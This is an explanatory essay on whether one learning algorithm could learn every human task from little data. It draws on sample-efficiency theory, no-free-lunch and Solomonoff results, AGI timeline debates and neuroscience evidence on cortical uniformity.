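# Is there one learning algorithm that could learn every human task from little data?

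## What the question asks

People learn an enormous range of tasks, most of them from far less data than AI systems need. A new accounts clerk, for example, starts with her schooling, a general sense of how offices work and perhaps a bookkeeping course. A colleague sits beside her for a few days. She files some invoices wrongly, is corrected, asks why one supplier is treated differently, and within weeks does the job mostly unaided. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that such people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Researchers disagree about whether a machine could do the same. The question is whether one learning algorithm, meaning one procedure for turning data or experience into skill, could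 master every human task from about as little data as a person needs.

An AI developer teaches a language model the clerk's job quite differently. The first and broadest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word) across a very large body of writing. The developer then pays people who know the job to produce material about it. In a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel writes that each skill requires hundreds of experts or more to write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how far a shortage of data could hold AI back, gives the example of OpenAI, which has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models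 as demonstrations. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives a reward for good results. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but the model attempts each problem hundreds to thousands of times, and the training strengthens whatever produced the attempts that scored well.

The developer then freezes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and releases the model, whereas the clerk is still learning in her second year. In 2025, the ability Patel found most lacking in models was continual learning, which means learning from experience after deployment and keeping what is learned. A model that helped him write an essay would pick up his preferences after a few paragraphs and lose them when the session ended. He compared using such a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first wrong note, writing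 down what went wrong, and handing the notes to the next pupil.

### The algorithm and the model it produces

Much of the argument depends on the distinction between a learning algorithm and the trained models it produces. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, starts with a neural network whose weights are random. It plays against itself and adjusts the weights based on the results. Running this procedure on chess produces a strong chess player that is no use at go. Running it again on go, from new random weights, produces a strong go player. The procedure is the learning algorithm, and the chess and go networks are trained models, each the result of running the algorithm on particular experience.

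Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Forethought's study relies a good deal on the observation that trained networks generalise badly, while learning algorithms work well in new fields. Engineers designed the Transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, a physicist's training does not enable her to practise medicine, but she could have learned medicine with the same ability she used to learn physics.

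This is right, but it leaves open how much data each new field requires. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. In a comment under *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, writes that everyone should keep that number in mind. The question here is about an algorithm that can learn a broad range of tasks without needing so much data.

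Some complaints about present systems concern trained models rather than the learning algorithm. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, observes in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) that DeepMind's MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, can play 57 Atari video games and would fail at a 58th. To assess the algorithm, one would have to train it on the 58th game and measure how much play it needed.

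The distinction between a learning algorithm and the model it trains is somewhat less clear for language models. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar notation in the prompt, a language model will often use the notation correctly, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on how computer scientists have thought about programs, describes it as models taking over, to a limited extent, the learning that algorithms used to do. A developer could therefore produce a system that learns from little data either by writing a better training procedure or by training a model, on a lot of data if necessary, that can then learn new tasks from little data.

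### Counting examples

Learning from little data is usually called sample efficiency. For a learner L, a task T and an error rate ε, let n(L, T, ε) be the smallest number of examples L needs to get at most a fraction ε of new cases wrong. The smaller n is, the more sample-efficient the learner. Because n depends on the task and the error rate, one learner may need fewer examples than another to reach 20 per cent error but more to reach 1 per cent.

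It also depends on what the learner knew beforehand. Suppose the task is to assign invoices to the right account with no more than 5 per cent errors, and that two learners need the following numbers of examples (the figures are invented):

| | No experience of bookkeeping | Has already kept another firm's books |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 2,000 | 20 |
| Learner B | 10,000 | 100 |

With equal experience, A needs a fifth as many invoices as B. But an inexperienced A needs 2,000, while an experienced B needs only 100. Someone who saw only those two numbers would wrongly conclude that B is the better learning algorithm. The table also leaves out the data B used to gain its experience. If B first worked through 50,000 of the other firm's invoices, it needed 50,100 in total. Which figure matters depends on whether one wants to know how much data the next job requires or how much is required when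 starting from nothing.

A learner's prior is what it assumes about a task before it sees any data on it, and may be built in, evolved or learned earlier. An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), recounted in the LessWrong essay, suggests how much human players rely on theirs. The experimenters took a simple platform game and removed the cues that people use. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, hid which surfaces would bear weight, made things with the same function look different, and turned the screen on its side so that gravity pulled the wrong way. When they masked the main cues about objects together, people took over twenty minutes to finish instead of under two, and explored almost at random. Removing most of these cues hardly affected a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller, related game, because it had never used them.

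From this the essay concludes that "sample efficiency" has no clear meaning until one states the learner's priors, and that many of the most striking comparisons between people and machines set an experienced learner against a blank one. Byrnes agrees that such comparisons are unfair but does not think this explains the whole gap. He replies that no generic algorithm known today could take in a childhood's worth of video, games and books and then learn to drive in a few dozen hours of practice, as a teenager does. If he is right, people would still need less data than today's algorithms even if both started with the same experience.

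### Which tasks are "all human tasks"?

The phrase has at least three readings, and they ask for different things.

"Every human task" may mean every task that some human does. These include the work of surgeons, violinists and number theorists, and no single person can do nearly all of them. An algorithm could meet this standard by producing a separate trained model for each occupation, much as one human design has produced billions of differently trained people. But it would still have to learn tasks that only the most gifted people can do.

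"Every human task" may instead mean every task that one human could learn. On this reading, a single learner must be able to learn any of these tasks but need not excel at all of them. They include tasks that do not exist yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes stresses that people invented farming, science and rocket ships with the same unmodified brain design, though none of these were part of life when that design evolved. A collection of trained skills, however large, would not satisfy this reading if it could not grow to include new kinds of work.

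Economists and AI companies tend to care about the reading in which "every task" means every economically useful task, or roughly whatever somebody will pay a person to do. This reading leaves out a good deal of life, and it is the only one of the three that a developer might largely satisfy without an algorithm that learns from little data. Patel points out that accountants and analysts have tasks that come up again and again. A company can gather data on them at great expense, train once, and spread the cost over billions of sessions. How much of a job this approach could cover depends on how much of the job consists of situations that nobody could have prepared for. Byrnes's own test is to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help, which is clearly economically useful and full of such situations.

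### Four claims in one question

People who say that a universal learning algorithm "exists" may have any of these in mind:

- It exists in mathematics. One can define a procedure that would learn every human task from little data, whether or not any machine could run it.
- It exists in nature. The human brain already runs one.
- Engineers could build one at an affordable cost in computation.
- Somebody will find it soon.

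For the algorithm to be found soon, in any sense that matters for the economy, engineers must be able to build it affordably. But being affordable to build is only weak evidence that it will be found soon. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones, needs little data unless the thing to be learned is enormously complex. It also needs infinite computation, as commenters under the LessWrong essay point out, so it supports the claim that such an algorithm is mathematically possible but not the claim that engineers can build one affordably. The brain is better evidence that finite computation is enough. But evolution had a very long time to produce it, and nobody understands how it works, so its existence doesn't show that engineers will find the algorithm soon.

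Estimates of the computation needed for human-level AI differ widely. Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming graphics chip would be enough to run such an AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. The LessWrong essay estimates that training would take at least about a thousand times the computation the best such chip could supply, because most known ways to save data use more computation. One is to give the learner a world model, a learned simulator of its environment in which it can plan or practise without acting in the real one. Each imagined hour replaces a real hour but takes processing time. Another is to make the model larger. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data, indicate that a larger model reaches the same error with fewer tokens, but the larger model takes more computation to run.

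People usually discuss "soon" in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as competently as a human. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs a discovery as large as the Transformer, and asks how long the wait might be. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has an even chance of lasting another *a* years. In its usual form, the chance that the wait exceeds *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*), so there is a one-in-four chance that it ends within *a*/3 years. The Transformer was nine years old, which gives a one-in-four chance of an equally large discovery within three years. For a discovery as large as deep learning, which he dates to sixteen years before, there is a one-in-four chance within about five years.

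The rule is appealing because it uses no knowledge of the problem, but that is also its weakness. It predicts when the next big discovery will come, which may not be the discovery that AGI needs. Bouchard distrusts any forecast that extends a trend without explaining what drives it. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. But that figure is also a judgement about how hard an unsolved problem is, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

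### When it comes, and how fast it goes

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called timelines. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and it is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes many years. Takeoff can be fast or slow whether it starts early or late.

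Byrnes gives separate numbers for the two. He expects the new kind of AI in "probably 5 to 25 years", and then expects it to go from looking irrelevant to far exceeding people in at most two years. He rejects a more gradual picture, which he associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In that picture, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so the world would have several years of plainly abnormal growth as a warning.

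In Forethought's study, a fast takeoff has a different cause, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and progress accelerates without additional hardware. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of such an explosion. This guess is about speed and doesn't depend on whether the explosion begins in 2028 or 2045.

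People draw different conclusions from the same observation, that models need far more data than humans do. Patel estimates that a leading model trains on close to a million times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood. Bouchard sees in gaps of this sort a basic scientific problem that nobody knows how to solve, and infers that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. Byrnes infers that a far better algorithm exists, since the brain runs one, and that the computers to run it will already be in place when somebody finds it, so abilities could jump. He has remarked that the two positions are compatible, because Bouchard's is mainly about how long the wait will be and his own is about what comes after it. Patel holds a version of both. He is pessimistic about the next few years because models lack continual learning, and he expects a "huge discontinuity" in their value once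 they have it. Both inferences require the gap to come mostly from differences in algorithms, but the LessWrong essay attributes most of it to unequal priors, smaller networks and the economics of training.

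## What theorems say about a universal learner

The best-known theorem about learning algorithms, the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to rule out a universal learner. David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that, averaged over all possible tasks, every learning algorithm predicts unseen cases only as well as a coin toss.

### No free lunch

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a new clerk has to learn which invoices need a manager's signature, and only three yes/no features could matter: whether the supplier is new, whether the amount is over £1,000, and whether it is in a foreign currency. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of invoice. A rule assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

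The clerk sees invoices of five kinds and learns the right answer for each. Eight rules fit those answers, one for each way of answering yes or no for the three remaining kinds (2³ = 8). For each remaining kind, four of the rules give yes and four give no, so either guess is right under four of them. Averaged over the eight rules, she therefore gets one and a half of the three kinds right. This average doesn't depend on how she guesses, which five kinds she saw or what the answers were, so it holds for every learner.

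*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a similar example with an odd result. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between methods, tests each one on data held back from training and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors. On Wolpert's average, this is no better than keeping the method that makes the most errors.

The problem with the averaging is that it gives all 256 rules equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the firm tossed a separate coin to decide the answer for each kind of invoice. Five tosses carry no information about the sixth, so nobody could learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an earlier analysis according to which this assumption defines a random universe "in which learning is impossible".

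Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm must give a formal reason for thinking that the world suits it. He did not claim that all algorithms are equal in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must also justify his uniform average, and that he never does. Wolpert later wrote, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how closely it is aligned with the tasks the world presents.

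A weaker theorem does not depend on a uniform average over tasks. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a task on which it fails and some other learner succeeds. For the clerk, one such task is the rule that gives the opposite of her guess for each of the three remaining kinds. She will get all three wrong, while a colleague who believed in that rule from the start will get them right. So no learner is universal over all conceivable tasks, and every learner needs a prior. This is an obstacle to learning every human task only if some of the failures are on tasks that people do.

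### What real data have in common

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one string in 1,024 has a program 11 or more bits shorter than itself. A task drawn uniformly at random from all possible tasks would therefore almost always have no pattern to find.

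Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real tasks are nothing like such a draw. They first prove that if a large enough dataset has random labels, no model of limited size can predict them appreciably better than chance. A model that does predict labels better than chance can be used to compress them, by storing the model and the information needed to correct its errors instead of the labels themselves. They compressed the labels of real datasets this way, using small networks for tables from many fields and image networks for two standard collections of pictures. Even counting the space for the network, the labels usually took up much less space, which would almost never happen with random labels.

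In another experiment, the researchers trained convolutional networks on tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. These networks are designed for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers turned each row of a table into a small picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring columns have no special connection, yet the networks predicted well. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

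Language models also favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*, and measured the probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Some of this preference must come from the architecture, because even an untrained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with random weights, produced repetitive sequences of ten symbols far more often than complicated ones.

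The same researchers doubt that small and large datasets need different learners. They combined an image network that does well with few pictures and a larger one that does well with many, and added a penalty for relying on the larger one. The combination did well on both small and large datasets.

All this is good evidence that one learner can serve many fields, but it is weaker evidence about learning from little data. One bound that Goldblum and colleagues use limits the gap between a rule's error in training and its error on new cases to

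√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*),

where *K* is the length of the rule in bits, *n* the number of examples and δ the chance that the bound fails. For a rule of 1,000 bits and a 1 per cent chance of failure, it takes about 140,000 examples to guarantee a gap below five percentage points. Such guarantees are pessimistic and real learners often beat them, but none of the experiments shows a learner managing with the few corrections that a clerk gets. Goldblum and colleagues also note that Transformers spend a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from carrying out many short programs that would generalise well.

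### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction applies the preference for short programs to every possible program. It uses a reference machine, a general-purpose computer that reads programs as strings of bits, and gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. To predict the next bit of a sequence, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with the bits so far and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

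Suppose a program of *K* bits generates the sequence. A mistake is any step at which programs with at least half of the remaining weight fail to predict the right bit. Each mistake removes at least half of that weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−*K*), the weight of the true program. So the number of mistakes is at most *K*, however long the sequence runs.

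Where the source involves chance, the relevant error is the gap between the predicted probability of the next bit and the true one. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result. If one squares these gaps and adds them up over the whole endless sequence, the expected total is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × *K*,

apart from a constant, where *K* is now the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. The proof again uses the weight of the true source. Because the vote includes that source with weight 2^(−*K*), it gives every sequence at least 2^(−*K*) times the source's own probability. The logarithm of the ratio between the two adds up prediction by prediction, so its expected total cannot exceed *K* ln 2. On each prediction the squared gap is at most half of the expected logarithm, hence the division by two. (*A Philosophical Treatise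 of Universal Induction* (2011) has *K* ln 2 instead, because its sum counts the gap for both values of the bit.)

For *K* = 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of plain text, the bound is about 347. Each prediction that is off by 0.5 or more contributes at least 0.25 to the total, so we should expect fewer than 1,400 such predictions, ever. For a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, the bound is about 347 million, which allows well over a billion such predictions. The guarantee is therefore strong for sources with short descriptions but nearly worthless for very complicated ones. Nobody knows how long a description of an accounts clerk's job would have to be.

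The answer also depends on the reference machine, because choosing a machine in effect means choosing a prior. On a machine with bookkeeping built in, the clerk's job has a much shorter program. Switching machines changes *K* by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But a translator of ten million bits would add about 3.5 million to the bound, far more than the number of corrections a clerk receives in a career.

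The other drawback is that no computer can carry out the method. It requires knowing which programs will eventually print the bits seen so far, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them.

Every predictor that a computer can run fails on some sequence of bits. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and always outputting the bit to which it gives the lower probability. The predictor will be wrong every time, while a learner that already had this program would be right every time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report stronger theorems by Gordon Belot (2021), which show that for each computable learner there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in other situations too, so no computable learner is best. The program that defeats the predictor contains a copy of it, so the argument guarantees failure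 only on tasks about as complicated as the predictor itself, and few human tasks require outguessing a particular machine.

### How close is close enough?

Engineers can still try to approximate the ideal by training a network to predict sequences from a wide mixture of tasks. The best possible network would behave like a weighted vote over those tasks, using the context to infer which one it faces. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a network whose total prediction loss is η bits higher than the best possible network's. The additional error is on the order of η when averaged over tasks, weighted as in the training mixture, but it can be on the order of η × 2^*K* on a single task of complexity *K*. With η = 0.001 and *K* = 20, that is about 1,000, and each further bit of complexity doubles it.

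The proof uses openings that are rare in training. Suppose one sequence in a million starts in a certain way, and a network predicts as well as the ideal predictor except after that opening, when it gives even odds on each of the next thousand bits. This adds at most a thousandth of a bit to the average loss per sequence, too little to notice in training. But a user whose task always starts that way gets a thousand useless predictions.

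This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that trained networks behave this badly. Li and Teng suggest that it helps explain why models score well on average but poorly on rare tasks. They also show that if no task is more than *C* times as common in use as it was in training, the error is at most of the order of log *C* + *C*η. A developer can keep *C* small by adding data on important tasks that the training mixture under-represents. AI companies do roughly this when they pay experts to write out each skill, but it only helps with tasks that somebody thought to add.

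### From predicting to acting

Most human work involves acting as well as predicting. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000, weights every computable environment by a prior like Solomonoff's and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI can still be among the worst agents if its prior uses the wrong reference machine.

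For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that can keep AIXI following it. The prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives another reward once the agent departs from it. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, this weight can be made so large that AIXI expects less than, say, 0.01 from any departure. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it does nothing, so it never discovers that departing would not have ended its rewards. In one of their examples, AIXI receives a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but it keeps following a policy that is right a third of the time, when random guessing would be right half the time.

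In Solomonoff's setting, a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so evidence eventually corrects for a bad prior. AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but it may never learn the results of those it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of universal Turing machine and that, unlike in prediction, no constant limits the harm from a bad choice.

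More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter point out that one agent guaranteed to do well eventually has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A clerk can learn what happens to firms that stop paying tax from somebody who tells her, without having to try it. The mathematical case for a universal learner is therefore much weaker for acting than for predicting.

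### Is human generality an illusion?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are not general learners. In their view, evolution fitted people for the narrow range of tasks that mattered to their survival, and people feel general because they cannot see their blind spots. They say humans are bad at chess by any objective standard, since a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is not particularly hard to write. They also appeal to the no free lunch theorems, and add that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

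One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already responded to the argument in December 2025, writing on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk hold that the brain, like a Turing machine, is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if this is true, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

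LeCun's side is right that a learner can learn only a sliver of the possible rules from little data. With ten yes/no features instead of three, the number of possible rules has 309 digits, and the only way to learn a typical one is to memorise all 1,024 answers. But human tasks are in that sliver by definition. Hassabis's defence is weak for a different reason. It assumes "enough time, memory and data", when the question is whether one algorithm could learn from little data. An old laptop with enough time and memory can also compute anything computable, but that doesn't enable it to learn bookkeeping in a few weeks.

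Chess is a poor test of learning from little data, because it measures a player's final strength. At ten games a day, Carlsen would need 11,000 years to play as many games as AlphaZero did in training. Higher mathematics is also a challenge to the claim that people adapt well only to what they evolved for. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, writes that evolution did not optimise the brain for algebraic number theory. He infers that the brain is unlikely to be near the limit of what is physically possible. This is consistent with the chess example and does not imply that human learning is narrow.

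The argument from finite energy applies to a single trained model that has to be good at everything at once. It does not apply to a learning algorithm, which doesn't have to use any energy on tasks that nobody wants done. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, but the same algorithm could have trained both. They do doubt that any single system will adapt as people do, because the brain is itself made up of many systems. But they propose aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed people at any human task, judged by how fast it learns. That goal is at least as ambitious as the universal learner considered here, though they decline to call it general.

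### Environments that do not repeat

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is impossible because human life is non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After a hundred rounds, a £100 stake is worth about £13,000 on average, but the typical player has about 50 pence.

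A developer who measures a model's error on a sample assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution. According to Landgrebe and Smith, people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour keeps departing from any such sample, so a low training error does not guarantee good performance later. This worry is fair for a model with frozen weights. Li and Teng's bound has the same gap, because *C* has no limit for a task that was missing from training.

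Some non-ergodic processes can still be learned. Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random and tosses it for ever. The first coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. The average over all histories is 50 per cent heads, but each history settles near 90 or 10 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic. A learner that knows both coins' biases and sees four heads and one tail can put the odds at 729 to 1 that it is the first coin. Solomonoff's bound requires only that the source have a computable description, not that it be ergodic.

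Landgrebe and Smith accept that simple examples do not carry over to real complex systems, because they say such systems lack recurrent patterns. Their argument therefore depends on that lack of patterns, which is an empirical claim. Goldblum and colleagues found that datasets of pictures and tables are compressible, which counts against the claim for those kinds of data, but nobody has made a similar measurement for a whole occupation.

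Landgrebe and Smith also reply to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because brains are physical. They say nobody could obtain the necessary model, which would have to specify the state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles. But engineers can build a learner without a model of what it will learn, as DeepMind did when it built AlphaZero without describing good chess. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they grant that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". So at least one physical system copes with environments that, on their account, no training sample can represent. The objection from non-ergodicity applies equally to the brain, so they would need a different reason to show that engineers could never build another such system.

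## The human brain as an existence proof

People learn human tasks from little data, so at least one physical system can do it. The brain may use one learning algorithm for everything, or it may contain hundreds of special-purpose mechanisms that evolution added one at a time. Engineers could hope to find a single algorithm, but hundreds of mechanisms would take far longer to reproduce and might be useless for a task that none of them suited.

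The argument for one algorithm starts from Byrnes's point that people took up farming, science and much else with a brain that had evolved before any of it existed. Evolution therefore cannot have supplied a separate mechanism for each of these tasks. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles much of the work in them, and it looks much the same throughout. So it probably learns in much the same way throughout, and a language area differs from a visual area mainly because it receives different signals.

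The premise about new tasks is fairly secure, although the brain can learn a new task by reusing an old mechanism. Readers recognise letters with parts of the visual system that evolved for recognising objects. Neuroscientists disagree much more about how uniform the cortex is and what would follow if it were uniform.

### How alike is the cortex?

*Brain mechanisms of vision* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1979) describes how the cortex appears in a casual look through a microscope. It has about 100,000 neurons under each square millimetre, arranged in half a dozen layers. The layers differ from one another, but each looks much the same from place to place.

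The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle found in the 1950s that neurons stacked vertically in the cortex respond to similar stimuli. He came to see the cortex as a set of replicated circuits, or modules, and in 1978 proposed that they process signals in a similar way in every region. He wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". Jeff Hawkins popularized the idea in *On Intelligence* (2004), where he credited Mountcastle with discovering a common algorithm. Mountcastle had claimed only that the processing was similar. The word "algorithm" is Hawkins's own, as Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out.

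Later anatomical studies have made the cortex look less uniform. Early counts found 80 to 120 neurons in a cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres wide, regardless of area or species, except in the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about 270. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans*, more recent work has not supported a standard cylinder. In monkeys, for instance, the fibres on which certain neurons receive their inputs branch simply in the primary visual cortex and more elaborately in each area further along. *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit* (Beul and Hilgetag, 2015) adds that the standard wiring diagram of the cortex comes from the primary visual cortex, an extreme case with unusually dense and distinct layers.

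Some of these differences appear very early. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* notes that neurons in the primary visual cortex and the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, already differ soon after they form. Other types of cell show no clear differences between areas, and in adult mice the areas between these two form a gradient. Haueis and Margulies (2026) report in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* that critics want to retire or replace Mountcastle's idea of the column as a building block that performs the same computation everywhere.

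This weakens the argument from appearance but doesn't refute the hypothesis. An engineer can build a neural network whose parts differ in size and wiring and still train all of them with one procedure. Conversely, two patches of tissue could look identical and follow different learning rules. A more informative test is to give a region unfamiliar signals and see what it learns.

### Sight in the auditory cortex

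Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. Signals from the eyes normally pass through one part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, on their way to the visual cortex, and signals from the ears pass through another part on their way to the auditory cortex. The researchers operated on newborn ferrets to cut off the auditory thalamus from its usual inputs, and fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. They left the connections between the thalamus and the cortex intact, so the auditory cortex then received signals from the eyes.

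The auditory cortex normally arranges sounds along one dimension, from low pitch to high. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues) found that the auditory cortex of the rewired animals contained a map of the two-dimensional visual field.

Many neurons in a normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and groups that prefer different angles sit around central points like the vanes of a pinwheel. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) looked for this pattern in four rewired ferrets and compared them with three normal ones. Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were as selective about angle as those in a normal visual cortex, but they formed only about a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre (1.1 instead of 4.5). The wiring inside the cortex had changed too.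 A tracer injected at one point marked about twelve patches of connected cells, as it does in visual cortex, compared with about four in normal auditory cortex.

Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how the researchers tested what the ferrets experienced. They rewired only one half of each ferret's brain and trained the animal to go left when the normal half received a light and right when it heard a sound. Then they showed it a light that only the rewired half could detect. A ferret that experienced this light as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left.

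The animals could use the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from finer ones, but they saw less sharply than with normal vision. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex mostly eliminated their response to the light and left their response to sounds intact, so their response to the light depended on this part of the cortex.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, admire these experiments but deny that the auditory cortex took on a new function. In their view, noticing a light requires only a generic ability to detect signals, and the tests never showed that the ferrets used their new map of angles. They also point out that the auditory and visual areas already had similar circuits. In both, signals arrive in a middle layer, local connections amplify them, and neighbouring cells inhibit each other. They leave open whether the experiment would have worked if the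 signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

This explanation is closer to the one-algorithm hypothesis than the title of their review suggests. If two areas perform the same operations on whatever signals arrive, they share something like an algorithm. The ferret experiments are therefore good evidence that the primary sensory areas learn in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about the areas a clerk uses to understand why one supplier gets different treatment.

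### The universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) defends a strong version of the hypothesis. Cannell proposes that people learn all their significant mental abilities. He thinks only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate. He describes a universal learning machine as having a prior over possible programs, an initial utility function (a measure of how good an outcome is) and an algorithm that keeps improving the machine's own program. An infant version would contain little else.

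Besides the ferrets, Cannell cites blind people who navigate by echoes and process them largely in the visual cortex. He also cites artificial neural networks trained on natural images, in which many different learning algorithms produce edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. He calls this a computational proof of the one-algorithm hypothesis. But if many algorithms produce the same detectors, finding those detectors in a brain is weak evidence of which algorithm produced them, or of whether other brain areas use the same one.

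Cannell also argues that a learner can be universal even if it fails to learn some things, just as an old Intel 486 processor is a general-purpose computer even though it cannot finish some computations in a human lifetime. Neither this argument nor Hassabis's defence of human generality settles how much data the learner needs.

Even in Cannell's account, the brain combines several learning systems rather than relying on one uniform learner. The cortex works with the hippocampus, cerebellum and basal ganglia. The hippocampus stores and recalls episodes, the cerebellum specialises more in movement, and the basal ganglia select actions and, he suggests, route information between regions. The amygdala and related structures supply something like a reward function. An engineer who copied this design would need several learning systems and a way to connect them, but still far fewer systems than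 there are human tasks.

### A crowded zoo

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold nearly the opposite view, called evolved modularity. In a passage that Cannell quotes, they compare the mind to "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", each solving a problem that human ancestors faced, such as recognising faces, choosing a mate or watching for predators. On this view, learning mostly adjusts programs that are already there.

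Part of the evidence is that nearly everyone's brain has the same specialised regions in the same places. Other evidence comes from behaviour. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, lists behaviours that evolutionary psychologists have found in all cultures, including music, dance and the use of pronouns, verbs and swear words. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky concluded from similar findings that intelligence comes from many different mechanisms rather than a single principle. Nielsen replies that common principles can produce many different structures, just as gravity explains the motions of both planets and comets.

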